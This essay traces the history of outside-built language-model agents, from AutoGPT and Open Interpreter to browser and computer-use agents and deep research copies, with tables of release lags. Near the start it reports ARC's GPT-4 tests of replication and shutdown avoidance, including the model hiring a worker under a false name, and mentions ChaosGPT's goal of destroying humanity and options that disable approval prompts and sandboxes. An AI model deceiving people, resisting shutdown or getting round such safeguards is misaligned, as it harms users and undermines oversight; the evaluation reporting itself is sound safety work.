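ARC Evals' transcript *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much help the model had. The prompt instructed it to hire a person and supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250. The team had no browsing tool yet, so a researcher carried out the model's browser commands by hand and typed back what appeared on the page. When the model tried to delegate a CAPTCHA to a copy of itself, the researcher replaced the model's text with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The attempt failed because the CAPTCHA had expired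 by the time the model submitted the answer.

ARC helped on purpose, to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach. AutoGPT's users ran a different experiment:

| | ARC's tests | AutoGPT in April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Early versions of GPT-4 | Released GPT-4, or GPT-3.5 |
| Goal | Replicate, gain resources, avoid shutdown | Anything the user typed |
| Web access | By hand in the TaskRabbit run | Automatic |
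| Memory | Model's own input in the TaskRabbit run, with a warning when space ran low | Recent history, files and a vector database |
| Person's role | Helped when the model got stuck | Approved each action, or nothing in continuous mode |
| Who could run it | ARC | Anyone with an API key |

ARC's negative result is more convincing for the versions it tested because they failed even with a researcher's help. It is weaker evidence about the released model, which OpenAI acknowledged had a longer context window and solved problems better. Both improvements were relevant to the limits ARC had found. OpenAI added that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

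Like ARC, one of the experts OpenAI had recruited to look for dangerous uses had a GPT-4 agent before release. The expert connected the model to tools for searching the scientific literature, finding molecules and checking whether suppliers sold them. The prompt used ReAct's sequence of thought, action and observation, and one tool stored papers in a vector database. Starting from a leukemia drug, the system found similar compounds that were for sale.

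OpenAI had therefore arranged tests of a loop, tools and a form of stored memory by the time it announced GPT-4. It also expected outsiders to build applications that could solve harder problems than the model could alone. The system card does not report any test of the final model working for hours on goals chosen by the public.

ARC was also a third party, so the first outside GPT-4 agent came before the model's public release, a negative lag. AutoGPT's 16 days are only the time until the general public could run one. ARC's evaluation team later made its approach more formal. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents from language models and tools, and this time researchers didn't help when an agent got stuck.

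### What the programs achieved

Mowshowitz wrote in April 2023 that AutoGPT had accomplished "nothing, absolutely nothing". He then softened this a little, noting that some users said it produced market research faster than GPT-4 or Bing alone. Otherwise, he found that it strayed from its task, repeated itself in loops and left work half-finished. The positive reports mostly concerned tasks that a chatbot could already do, though AutoGPT needed somewhat less prompting. He also noticed that few people were boasting about results, which is suspicious given how many admirers the program had.

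People who tried the programs described the same problems. A commenter on the LessWrong post had spent several days with both programs and was surprised at how hard it was to get useful planning out of them. Even simple jobs, such as writing blog posts from a list or book chapters from an outline, went off track. The commenter pointed out that in a chat window the user constantly gives the model hints and can ask for another answer after a misunderstanding. Some of the coherence people had seen in GPT-4 came from this guidance, which an autonomy loop removes.

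Small errors also add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the result, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A 20-step task succeeds 36% of the time at 95% per step, and 82% of the time at 99%. This formula underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and repair their mistakes, and overestimates it for a program like BabyAGI, which can store an invented result and build later tasks on it.

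The loops were also expensive. AutoGPT's developers wrote that a full day of development could easily cost $20 in model calls, and advised users to set spending limits. Some of the expense was avoidable, as stevenic nearly halved the number of model calls in his own version by removing the helper agents. He judged that they made no decisions the main model couldn't have made itself.

Developers could thus add autonomy by writing a loop, but reliability depended on the model's accuracy at each step and on extensive work on prompts and tools. The README called AutoGPT an experiment, warned that it might not perform well in complex business situations, and asked anyone who found otherwise to share their results.

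By most accounts people had largely stopped using the original programs by late 2023, but the date is hard to confirm. GitHub stars don't show when use fell, since few people remove a star from a project they no longer use, and AutoGPT's developers were still releasing new versions in July 2023. A retrospective on a teaching site, VIPS's *AutoGPT (Original 2023)*, calls the program "unreliable, expensive, and loopy" and lists it as deprecated. A clearer sign that the original had been abandoned came in September 2024, when the developers reorganised the repository around a new product, the AutoGPT Platform, and moved the original program to a folder for older code. The repository kept its name and stars, but its more recent README describes software for building and running agents that automate workflows.

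### How people reacted

AI researchers were mostly excited. Karpathy called AutoGPT and its imitators the "next frontier of prompt engineering". Latent Space declared autonomous agents the next great application of language models, but compared them to self-driving cars in about 2015, which still needed a driver's hands on the wheel. Others suspected that the demonstrations exaggerated what the programs could do, as in a LessWrong discussion titled *"GPT agents" are cool experiments, but the demos look sort of fake?*

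The programs caused both alarm and relief among people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Almost immediately, one user set up ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT with the goal of destroying humanity. It got nowhere, but it showed that someone would give an agent such a goal. The LessWrong post on agentized LLMs reported a first visceral fear of AI on reading ChaosGPT's output. The same post argued that these agents might be easier to control than expected, since people can state the agents' goals in English and read their reasoning.

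The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a similar argument in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, holding that an agent whose goals are stored in readable language behaves more predictably than other kinds of AI. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, approved when BabyAGI refused a request to turn the world into paperclips, a standard example of how a harmless-sounding goal could end in disaster.

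Mowshowitz welcomed the programs because he thought people would inevitably turn models into agents, and he preferred that they start while the agents were too weak to do much damage. Sarah Constantin, whose argument he discussed, doubted that programs like AutoGPT were a step toward dangerous AI. She thought they lacked a causal model of the world and goals that would stay stable as their understanding changed. Mowshowitz thought years of public tinkering with wrappers could supply the stable goals.

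The LessWrong post had predicted an internet full of such agents within a year. A follow-up comment, written after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, acknowledged that progress had been slower. It explained that models needed special training to reason well over many steps, without which the loop added less than the author had expected, and that agents struggled to read web pages as text. The comment also cited a lack of interest, since developers had put more effort into improving models than agents.

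## Code execution and whether Open Interpreter came first

By 1 April 2023, AutoGPT could write a program and run it, according to its author. Running code is the most general power a wrapper can give a model, since a program can do arithmetic, edit files, fetch web pages and start other programs. Open Interpreter, a free third-party program from the summer of 2023, is among the best-known wrappers built for this purpose. The dates support the claim that it ran a model's code on the user's own computer before OpenAI did, but not its reputation for having been ahead of OpenAI in code execution generally.

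Suppose a user has a spreadsheet of 10,000 sales and wants the average price. A model that can only produce text would have to read every row, which may not fit in its context window, and would probably get the arithmetic wrong. If the wrapper can run code, the model writes a few lines of Python, and the wrapper runs them and returns the answer as text. If one row contains "n/a" instead of a price, the program stops with an error. The wrapper sends the error message to the model, which writes a second version that skips such rows.

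Programmers tried code execution with language models before GPT-4 was released. Latent Space's *Code Interpreter == GPT 4.5*, an essay and podcast from July 2023, traces the idea to a prompt that Riley Goodside wrote in 2022, "You are GPT-3 and you can't do math". Amjad Masad of the coding site Replit and the developer Sharif Shameem then built their own versions.

### ChatGPT plugins and Code Interpreter

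OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins on 23 March 2023, nine days after GPT-4. Most of the first plugins connected ChatGPT to another company's service. Twelve companies had built these, including the travel site Expedia and the restaurant-booking site OpenTable. To make a plugin, a company wrote a short file giving the service's name and purpose, and a specification of the requests the service accepted. When a user turned the plugin on, ChatGPT added this documentation to the model's prompt, so the model could request a flight or a table when the conversation called for it.

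OpenAI built two plugins itself, a web browser and Code Interpreter. Code Interpreter ran the model's Python programs on OpenAI's servers. Each session lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit, so one program could use the results of an earlier one. Users could upload files and download finished work. The session ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps a program away from other systems, and had no internet access. OpenAI conceded that the lack of internet access made the tool less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

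Few people could use Code Interpreter at first. Latent Space reports that testers gained access in April, May and June. On 6 July, OpenAI announced on Twitter that all ChatGPT Plus subscribers would have it "over the next week" (post reproduced by Search Engine Journal). The rollout was faster than announced. Pastis (2023), writing in Fortune, dates the release to 7 July, and Latent Space gives 6 to 8 July for about two million subscribers, who had to turn the feature on in their settings.

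Simon Willison, a programmer who had been testing Code Interpreter for a couple of months, said on the podcast that it would write code, run it, get an error and try again, sometimes four or five times before it reached the right solution. OpenAI's version therefore had a small autonomy loop of its own, although the loop ended once the user's question was answered.

Google, like OpenAI, was giving its chatbot the ability to run code. It announced the feature for Bard in June 2023, but Latent Space found that Bard managed only simple programs, such as adding numbers or reversing text. A month later, the prompt from Google's own advertisement failed.

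### Three outside projects

Rick Lamers created the gpt-code-ui repository on 10 May 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *ricklamers/gpt-code-ui*. *GPT-Code UI*, a page by the software vendor Kanaries, attributes the project to his frustration with the wait for OpenAI's Code Interpreter. Users installed it with one command and typed requests into a web page, and the model's code ran in a Python session on their own machines. They could choose GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and could upload and download files as in Code Interpreter.

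The repository for codeinterpreter-api dates from 10 July, according to Ecosyste.ms' *shroominic/codeinterpreter-api*. Its developer, Shroominic, had wanted to add code execution to a bot for the chat service Discord. Shroominic had never tried OpenAI's tool and knew it from YouTube videos. OpenAI offered no API for Code Interpreter, so other programs couldn't call it, and Shroominic set out to fill that gap. The project was a LangChain agent with a Python session as its tool. LangChain's existing Python tool lost its variables after every run and couldn't handle files, so Shroominic wrote a replacement called CodeBox.

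Open Interpreter's repository followed on 14 July, according to RepositoryStats' *OpenInterpreter / open-interpreter*. Its developer launched it on 30 August on the programmers' forum Hacker News, and wrote in the launch post that he had built it over the summer (Killian, 2023, *Show HN*). The program runs in a terminal (a window for typed commands) and gives the model a single function, `exec()`, which takes the name of a programming language and the code to run. The program sends the output back to the model, which can then write more code. At launch it could use GPT-4 or Code Llama, an open model that runs on the user's own computer.

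OpenAI influenced both the timing and the design of these two July projects. Both relied on function calling, an early form of tool calls that OpenAI had added to its models in June. Killian did not present Open Interpreter as the original. Its description on the package index PyPI, *Open Interpreter*, calls it a locally running implementation of OpenAI's Code Interpreter and ends with a quotation from OpenAI's March announcement.

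### The lead under each definition

The outsiders' lead over OpenAI depends on which OpenAI product counts as the equivalent, and the table uses three candidates. The last is Codex CLI, a terminal coding agent that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 and that runs code on the user's computer. Positive numbers mean the outsiders were first.

| Outside version | Date in 2023 | Lead over Code Interpreter's announcement (23 March 2023) | Lead over its release to all Plus subscribers (6 July 2023) | Lead over Codex CLI (16 April 2025) |
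|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT running its own code | 1 April | −9 days | 96 days | 746 days |
| gpt-code-ui, repository | 10 May | −48 | 57 | 707 |
| codeinterpreter-api, repository | 10 July | −109 | −4 | 646 |
| Open Interpreter, repository | 14 July | −113 | −8 | 642 |
| Open Interpreter, public launch | 30 August | −160 | −55 | 595 |

No outsider in the table came before OpenAI's March announcement of Code Interpreter. Using that date favors OpenAI, though, because hardly anyone could use the tool then.

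AutoGPT and gpt-code-ui came before OpenAI's July release, but Open Interpreter did not. Its repository appeared 8 days after the announcement and 6 days after the rollout ended. The 55-day gap to its launch post is more reliable, because that post invited strangers to try the program. The lead of gpt-code-ui was at most 57 days, because Lamers may have needed days or weeks to get it working.

Open Interpreter has a clear lead only if the equivalent has to run on the user's own computer. By that standard, it came 595 days before Codex CLI. *24th February 2025* (Willison, 2025) dates Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent coding agent for the terminal, to that day. Open Interpreter could also run Anthropic's Claude 2, so it led Anthropic by up to 544 days. That lead may be a little shorter, because its launch post mentions only GPT-4 and Code Llama, and Claude 2 appears among the options in version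 0.1.7.

Even then, Open Interpreter was not the first outside program to run a model's code on users' computers. AutoGPT and gpt-code-ui had done so that spring. Killian's program added a simple design for this one purpose, with a choice of programming languages and models.

Outsiders were also ahead if the comparison is limited to code execution that other software could call. Shroominic wanted this, and OpenAI did not sell it in July 2023. The codeinterpreter-api project came out four days after Code Interpreter but before any API for it.

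AutoGPT brought code execution to the public 18 days after GPT-4's release. Open Interpreter's repository appeared 122 days after the release, and its launch came at 169 days. Measuring the lag by Open Interpreter's launch would make outsiders look about nine times slower than they were.

### What each system allowed

Comparing dates ignores the difference between running a model's code in a closed sandbox and running it on an ordinary laptop. The code can reach different things in each, and that matters more for safety than who was first.

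| System | Where code runs | Internet | Files | Time limit | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Interpreter, July 2023 | OpenAI's servers | Blocked | Uploads up to 100 MB | 120 seconds | Turned on once in settings |
| gpt-code-ui | User's computer | No block described | Upload and download | None described | None described |
| codeinterpreter-api | User's computer | Open | Reads and writes files | None described | None described |
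| Open Interpreter | User's computer | Open | Any on the computer | None | Before code runs, unless turned off |
| Claude Code, February 2025 | User's computer | Can send code to GitHub | Reads and edits the project | None described | User kept involved "at every step" |
| Codex CLI, April 2025 | User's computer | Blocked in automatic mode | Writes mainly to the project folder | None described | Three modes |

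Open Interpreter's developers listed Code Interpreter's limits as reasons to use their program instead. OpenAI's service had no internet access, deleted all files when a session ended, and had a fixed set of packages (ready-made code that a program can load). Latent Space counted over 330 packages in the set, and users had found a way to add others. For a while, Willison could upload a missing package and have it installed. By July this no longer seemed to work, and he was "heartbroken". OpenAI could block this for everyone at once because the sandbox was on its own servers.

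Outside the sandbox, the code could do much more. Shroominic illustrates what internet access adds with a request to plot the price of Bitcoin in 2023. The agent downloads current prices from Yahoo Finance and draws the chart. If a package is missing, the agent installs it and tries again. Open Interpreter could also control the Chrome browser, edit videos and add subtitles to every film in a folder.

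Open Interpreter's developers warned that generated code could cause data loss or security risks, so by default the program showed the code and waited for the user's permission. When Willison later tried it, he asked for the largest files on his desktop. The program displayed Python code, asked whether to run it, then listed the files, starting with a 4.06 GB screen recording.

A permission prompt only helps people who can judge the code. Latent Space cites Ethan Mollick, a business professor who doesn't know Python, as someone who got a great deal out of Code Interpreter. In OpenAI's sandbox, a bad program could at worst spoil his uploaded files, and he still had the originals. To run the same program on his own laptop, he would have had to approve code he couldn't read.

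Users could also start Open Interpreter with `-y`, which let it run everything without confirmation. The developers advised these users to "watch Open Interpreter like a self-driving car" and be ready to close the terminal. They also suggested using a restricted online environment such as Google Colab, though this loses much of the benefit of running code locally.

Codex CLI's launch settings were more cautious. According to the instructions OpenAI (2025) published with the program, the default mode, Suggest, let the agent read project files but required approval for every change and command. Auto Edit removed the approval for file changes. Full Auto also removed it for commands, but cut off network access and confined the agent to the project folder and temporary files. The program also displayed a warning if the folder was not under version control, which lets users undo changes.

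Codex CLI therefore did not match the internet access that Open Interpreter had offered in 2023. OpenAI planned to let users pre-approve particular commands to run with the network on, once it was confident in additional safeguards. If an equivalent must run code on the user's machine with open internet access and without asking for approval, Open Interpreter's lead over OpenAI was longer than 595 days.

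### Why the early copies attracted few users

A Latent Space essay reported that open-source attempts to copy Code Interpreter after the March demonstration had "mostly flopped". Those attempts can't have included Open Interpreter, because Willison (2023), in *10th July 2023*, linked to the essay on that day, four days before Open Interpreter's repository existed. They may have included gpt-code-ui, which had been public for some weeks, but Latent Space does not name the copies.

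Latent Space's explanation was that OpenAI had released a sandbox and a better model together. Users found that the model behind Code Interpreter wrote better code than the ordinary GPT-4, worked through several steps alone, and judged well when to stop and ask the user to choose. Outsiders could build a sandbox for running Python within weeks, but they could only call the models OpenAI sold them.

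The evidence for a better model was anecdotal. Latent Space conceded that its claims about the model's quality were hard to check because, without an API, nobody outside OpenAI could run standard tests on it. Some of the praise came from users who believed ordinary GPT-4 had got worse since March, though OpenAI maintained that it had not changed.

Access is a simpler explanation. Until OpenAI opened the GPT-4 API to all paying customers on 6 July, anyone still on the waiting list had to run gpt-code-ui on GPT-3.5. Many people who compared it with ChatGPT's version were probably comparing a weaker model with a stronger one, whether or not OpenAI had trained a special version for code. The copies also required users to install software and pay for API calls, while a ChatGPT subscriber only had to change a setting.

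Later popularity is consistent with this. Open Interpreter, launched in July after the GPT-4 API opened, had 58,120 GitHub stars by February 2025, while gpt-code-ui had about 3,600 in May 2025. The other July project, codeinterpreter-api, had about 3,800 by September 2026, but its package had only 192 downloads in the previous month and nobody had changed the code in a year. Stars don't measure how well the projects worked, and GPT-4 access can't explain the gap between Open Interpreter and codeinterpreter-api. Open Interpreter may have appealed to more people because they could use it directly, whereas codeinterpreter-api was a component for developers.

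### From Devin to Codex

Code Interpreter and its copies mostly answered one request at a time, while coding agents work on whole software projects. Cognition, a third-party startup, announced a prominent coding agent, Devin, on 12 March 2024, well before Anthropic or OpenAI had a terminal agent (Wu, 2024, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*). Devin had a shell, a code editor and a browser inside a sandbox, and Cognition claimed it could carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions.

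That was 349 days before Claude Code, which Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes as the company's first agentic coding tool. Devin's lead was at most that long, since the public may not have been able to use Devin that day. Claude Code also began as a limited research preview. The two tools are only roughly equivalent, because Devin worked in its own computing environment and Claude Code worked in the developer's terminal.

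By then, outside companies could test a model before its release. Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet includes results from early tests by Cognition, Replit and Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features. These companies had working products before they received the model, so their lag for it was negative.

OpenAI's Codex CLI followed Claude Code by 51 days. Willison (2025), in *16th April 2025*, thought it looked like OpenAI's version of Claude Code, with the important difference that OpenAI published the code under the Apache 2 licence, which lets anyone copy and change it.

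Open Interpreter began as an outside imitation of an OpenAI product. According to GitPedia's *Openinterpreter*, a copy of the project's description from June 2026, it is now "a fork of OpenAI's Codex", meaning a separate version built from the code of OpenAI's own wrapper. Volunteers maintain a copy of the original Python program.

The fork also makes the repository's date misleading. The project kept its GitHub history and had nearly 64,000 stars in June 2026, most of them given to the old program. Its repository dates from July 2023, 642 days before OpenAI released the Codex CLI code it now contains, so sorting by repository date would put the copy before the original.

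The change reflects how developers now train models. Willison quotes an OpenAI insider who said the company trains its Codex models "in the presence of the harness", so that they learn to use tools and check results. In 2023, a wrapper was an addition to a finished model, and an outsider could write one about as well as OpenAI could. If a model learns to work inside a particular wrapper, a new one starts at a disadvantage, so it makes sense to copy the developer's.

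Open Interpreter applies this reasoning to other companies' models. It focuses on cheap models with openly available parameters, such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. Its `/harness` command switches between imitations of several wrappers, including Claude Code and the tools that go with Kimi and Qwen. Pozo Ramos writes in *Open Interpreter* that the purpose is to get the best performance out of each model. The outsiders' contribution has shifted from enabling models to run code to matching them with existing wrappers.

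One project shows that outsiders no longer need to rebuild what a developer has published, though it can't establish that developers now always come first. According to the newsletter writer rickhigh, xAI and DeepSeek also publish their wrapper code. When a company releases a model and an open wrapper together, outsiders have a working agent on the first day, and their lead over the developer is zero or negative.

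The company's safety limits are also easier to remove in this arrangement. Nobody outside OpenAI could connect Code Interpreter's sandbox to the internet in 2023. Codex CLI's limits are part of a program on the user's machine, and the program's licence lets anyone rewrite them. In the current Open Interpreter, the `--yolo` option turns off both the approval prompts and the sandbox. Pozo Ramos notes that the option is meant only for throwaway environments, but the user decides where to run it.

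## Agents that operate browsers and computers

Open Interpreter could control Chrome by running code. A wrapper can also let a model use a browser as a person does, one click or line of typing at a time. Outsiders tried this almost two years before GPT-4, and no later kind of agent took them as long.

### GPT-3 in a browser

In June 2021, a year after OpenAI released GPT-3, Shameem (2021), who helped develop the early code-running wrappers, gave the model access to Chrome and the objective "please buy me Airpods".

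A browser holds each page as a tree of headings, links, buttons and text boxes called the document object model (DOM). A program can give a language model the DOM as text, but a shop's page is long and the original GPT-3 could handle only about 2,000 tokens at a time. Shameem's program therefore cut a simplified DOM into pieces and sent each one in a separate prompt, along with the objective and the possible actions. Each prompt produced one suggested action, and further prompts compared the suggestions to choose the best, "sort of like a tournament bracket". If two suggestions are compared at a time, a page of 16 pieces takes four rounds and a page twice as long takes five. Waiting time therefore grows slowly with page length, but cost grows in proportion to it because every piece needs its own call.

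Shameem reported at the time that the program found the AirPods product page and then "got sidetracked with Walmart's privacy policy". The 12-month lag is therefore the time to a demonstration that failed at its task. Later accounts differ from Shameem's report. Bickett recalls in *The Self-Operating Computer Framework* that the program bought the AirPods, and Latent Space also describes it as a demonstration of buying them. Shameem's post included no code that others could run, so it has no publication lag.

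*We built a conversation commerce tool powered by GPT-3* (2021), a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that a shopping assistant called Friday took orders by text message and bought the goods on Amazon using Selenium, a browser automation program. GPT-3 probably only interpreted the messages, since a fixed script can handle checkout at a single shop.

The best-known early browser agent that the public could run was NatBot, by Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Friedman (2022) posted a demonstration on 29 September 2022 at 23:38 UTC and promised to publish the code shortly. Ecosyste.ms' *natbot* (2022) dates the repository to four minutes later. Friedman said the hardest part was fitting a page into a single prompt, and he hired a freelancer for it. According to Latent Space, the agent could make a restaurant reservation across Google Search and Google Maps from one instruction.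 Friedman called it "quite flakey" and a toy. One person who tried it replied that Walmart's site had blocked it as a bot in about five seconds.

NatBot came out about 27 months after GPT-3, but Friedman wrote that he had been playing with the idea for only a couple of days, so engineering time explains little of the delay. Part of the delay comes from counting from GPT-3's original release, because OpenAI had improved the models in the meantime, most visibly by training versions to follow instructions. The rest is probably because few developers were trying to build agents.

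By March 2023 the idea of steering a browser with a language model was familiar. The repository for BrowserGPT, another program of this kind, dates from five days after GPT-4's release, according to Ecosyste.ms' *BrowserGPT* (2023). The program may have run on an older model at first, since GPT-4's API had a waiting list. The drop from 27 months to 5 days still shows how much of the early lag was the time the idea took to spread.

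### Two ways to operate a page

NatBot and BrowserGPT worked from a page's text and structure. A wrapper of this kind lists the parts of the page that a user can operate and gives each one a number:

```
1  link    "Home"
2  textbox "Search products"
3  button  "Search"
```

If the model outputs `type 2 "headphones"` and then `click 3`, the wrapper looks up elements 2 and 3, types "headphones" into the first and clicks the second. The wrapper can't miss the button because it doesn't have to find it on the screen. This works with any model that reads text, so the method was available from GPT-3 onwards.

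Shortening the DOM may also remove a page's layout, its pictures, and any sign of which of two identical buttons is nearer to a price. Bickett, who built a commercial browser agent at the writing-software company HyperWrite after trying NatBot, found that models struggled to understand a page from its code alone. Desktop programs are harder still because many offer no readable structure.

A wrapper that sends the model screenshots and clicks where the reply directs, as Anthropic's computer use tool does, avoids these problems. The same wrapper works for a browser, a spreadsheet or a game. It needs a model that accepts images and can locate items in them precisely. GPT-3 had neither ability and no wrapper could add them, so developers could not use this technique until models had both.

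Latent Space predicted in April 2023 that GPT-4's ability to read images would greatly help desktop agents. OpenAI had announced that ability with the model in March, but API customers couldn't send GPT-4 images until 6 November, 237 days later. It makes sense to count the lag for image-based agents from 6 November, because counting from the announcement would include months when API customers couldn't use the feature.

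### What outsiders built on image input

Three projects appeared within about five weeks of each other. One of them, GPT-4V-Act, used GPT-4's image input to operate web pages. Its public repository dates from 21 October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GPT-4V-Act* (2023). The API did not yet accept images, so the lag is minus 16 days. Its author may have used the model through ChatGPT, where paying users could already upload pictures.

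GPT-4V-Act depended on research that was four days old. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had reported on 17 October that GPT-4 could refer to parts of an image much more reliably if a program first drew marks on them. GPT-4V-Act numbered every element a user could operate (Ecosyste.ms, *GPT-4V-Act*). The model only had to output a number, and the program converted it into a mouse position.

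vimGPT solved the same problem with an existing browser extension, Vimium, which lets people navigate Chrome from the keyboard by showing a short code beside each link. The model could read the codes from the screenshot and type one. Ecosyste.ms' *vimGPT* (2023) dates the repository to 02:03 UTC on 7 November, which was still the evening of 6 November in California. According to the project's notes, it was hard to tell what the model wanted to click without access to the page's DOM, and the model detected nothing when the image resolution was too low.

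Self-Operating Computer controlled the whole desktop. Josh Bickett started it before the API accepted images, because he expected the feature soon, and Ecosyste.ms' *self-operating-computer* (2023) dates the repository to 4 November. The wrapper gave the model an objective and a screenshot, and let it click, type, press a key or declare the task done. He first tried it with LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images, but couldn't get it to work reliably. On 6 November he connected the new GPT-4 model and asked for a poem in a new note. The model moved the cursor to the note, clicked on it and wrote the poem. This is a single anecdote, but it compares two models in much the same wrapper, and the wrapper was useful only with the model that could read a screen well enough.

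Bickett then spent about three weeks fixing bugs before he released the program. VentureBeat's *The 'self-operating' computer emerges* reproduces his launch post, dated 27 November, 21 days after image input reached the API. He believed his program was the first project of its kind. GPT-4V-Act's repository is two weeks older, but that program operated only web pages.

Bickett's program was weakest at choosing where to click. It put a grid over the screenshot and asked the model to estimate a position as percentages of the screen's width and height. On a screen 1,440 pixels wide, a horizontal error of three percentage points moves the click by 43 pixels, which is often enough to hit the wrong button. The developers later tried numbered marks, and then a method in which a separate program located all the text on the screen and the model chose a word to click. According to Ecosyste.ms, they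 judged the text method best in their own tests and made it the default. Bickett noticed that Open Interpreter 0.2.0 also used text recognition for precise clicks.

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, a 2024 paper, measured how much the pointing problem limited web agents. GPT-4 planned tasks on live websites and completed 51.1% of them when people carried out its plans, far more than text-only models did. The success rate was substantially lower when software had to turn each plan into a click, a step called grounding. Numbered marks worked poorly on web pages, and the best automatic method combined the page's code with a screenshot.

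In late 2023, GPT-4 could plan much of a web agent's work, but the wrappers of the time could not carry out everything it planned. Anyone who tested the model only with those wrappers would have underestimated it. A better way of clicking would have raised its success rate with no change to the model.

### Anthropic, Browser Use and OpenAI

Anthropic released computer use as a public beta in its API on 22 October 2024. It had trained Claude to read screenshots and return the coordinates of a click, so developers only had to write a short loop around the model. OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used its own browser. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) explains that the model behind Operator combined GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success. The model learned to use buttons, menus and text fields directly,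 which addressed the weakness that the community projects had worked around with grids and marks.

Browser Use, now one of the most popular browser agents, was released between the two. Ecosyste.ms' *browser-use* (2024) dates its repository to 31 October 2024, nine days after Anthropic's release, and an early copy of that index already includes a README from 5 November. Browser Use returned to NatBot's approach of extracting the interactive elements of a page and letting the model choose one by number. It therefore doesn't depend on the model's ability to click the right spot on the screen, and it works with models from many companies.

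The table shows how far each project led the two companies. Negative numbers mean that the company was first.

| Outside version | Date | Lead over Anthropic's computer use (22 October 2024) | Lead over OpenAI's Operator (23 January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatBot, repository | 29 September 2022 | 754 days | 847 days |
| GPT-4V-Act, repository | 21 October 2023 | 367 | 460 |
| vimGPT, repository | 7 November 2023 | 350 | 443 |
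| Self-Operating Computer, launch | 27 November 2023 | 330 | 423 |
| Browser Use, repository | 31 October 2024 | −9 | 84 |

The first four projects used OpenAI's models, so the Operator column shows how far they were ahead of OpenAI. The Anthropic column compares them with a rival's product, but it is the better match for Self-Operating Computer because Anthropic's computer use could control the desktop, while Operator controlled only a browser. If OpenAI's equivalent must also control the desktop, Self-Operating Computer's lead is longer than 423 days.

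Browser Use's lead over Operator is shorter when measured from its launch. *Browser Use* (2025), a page on the product-announcement site Product Hunt, dates the launch to 16 January 2025, one week before Operator's. The hosted version came out on 13 February, three weeks after Operator.

These leads are long, but they compare products of very different quality. Friedman's and Bickett's programs were experiments that often failed, while the companies released theirs after training models for the task. Outsiders showed that a model could operate a screen about a year before the developers did, but the developers were ahead in making it click accurately. Outsiders could not catch up on accuracy by writing a better loop, because most of the improvement came from training.

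### Copies of deep research and Manus

Two projects in early 2025 copied finished products, as gpt-code-ui did in 2023. For these copies, the lag starts at the original product's release, and the developers can choose any model on sale that day.

OpenAI's deep research searches the web over many steps and writes up what it finds. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, gave itself 24 hours to build an open version. Its post, *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025), appeared on 4 February, which the post says was the day after OpenAI's release. It reported results on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that require several steps of searching and reasoning. One GAIA question asks which of the fruits in a 2008 painting were on the October 1949 breakfast menu of a particular ocean liner, so an agent has to identify the fruits, work out which ship is meant and find its menu.

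Hugging Face's 24-hour copy of OpenAI's system answered 55.15% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.36% for the original. GPT-4 without any wrapper scored under 7%, so the copy achieved most of the improvement. Its text browser and file-reading tool came from Magentic-One, a Microsoft Research agent that had scored about 46%, and its loop came from Hugging Face's own library, smolagents. The 24 hours were spent assembling and tuning these parts.

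The team's main change was to have the model write its actions as code instead of separate structured requests. Four searches of five steps each would take 20 requests but only one short program. When the team went back to structured requests, the same system scored 33%.

The difference was larger on harder questions. GAIA has three levels of difficulty. The scores below for OpenAI and Manus are the companies' own, as reported by eWeek in *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI's?*, Flensted (2025) in *Manus AI Statistics and Facts (2025)*, and Hugging Face. The copy's scores by level come from a third project, as reported in *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report on another agent.

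| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 74.3% | 69.1% | 47.6% |
| Hugging Face's copy, with OpenAI's o1 | 67.9% | 53.5% | 34.6% |
| Manus | 86.5% | 70.1% | 57.7% |
| OpenManus | None published at launch | | |

Hugging Face's copy of OpenAI's Deep Research was 6.4 points behind the original on the easiest questions, 15.6 behind on level 2 and 13 behind on level 3. Two missing parts, the model and a proper browser, probably account for most of the gap. OpenAI's product ran on a version of o3 trained for web tasks, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities*, and outsiders couldn't call that model. The Decoder writes that the copy used open models, but Futurism reports that project leader Aymeric Roucher said it had worked well with OpenAI's o1, and JoyAgent-JDGenie also lists o1. The copy also read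 web pages only as text, and the team expected to need something like Operator for full parity.

A later test suggests that a newer model alone would not have closed the gap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran Hugging Face's wrapper with other models and measured 62.8% with GPT-5, which came out six months after the copy, but only 32.7% with the public version of o3. The settings may differ from Hugging Face's, but the o3 result suggests that a stronger model won't necessarily do better in a wrapper built around another one.

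The copy was also fragile. In comments on Hugging Face's post, people who tried the public demonstration described waiting behind more than a hundred users and then getting an error. In one case the wrapper collected 419,624 tokens of text for a model that accepted 128,000. Benchmark scores don't reflect this kind of failure, which would put off anyone who wanted to use the agent for work. Hugging Face had largely reproduced OpenAI's wrapper, but OpenAI kept the trained model, so Futurism's view that the episode showed how replaceable OpenAI's tools had become is true only of the wrapper.

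### Manus and OpenManus

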